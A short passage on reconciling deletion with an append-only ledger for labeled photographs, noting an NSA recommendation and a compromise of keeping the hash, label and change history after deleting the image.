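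Deletion is harder to reconcile with a permanent ledger. NSA recommends an append-only database where feasible, but accepts that an organization may need to delete old material. One compromise is to delete the photograph and keep its hash, label and history of changes. The agency could still prove which label the photograph had and who changed it, but nobody could check the label against the photograph.
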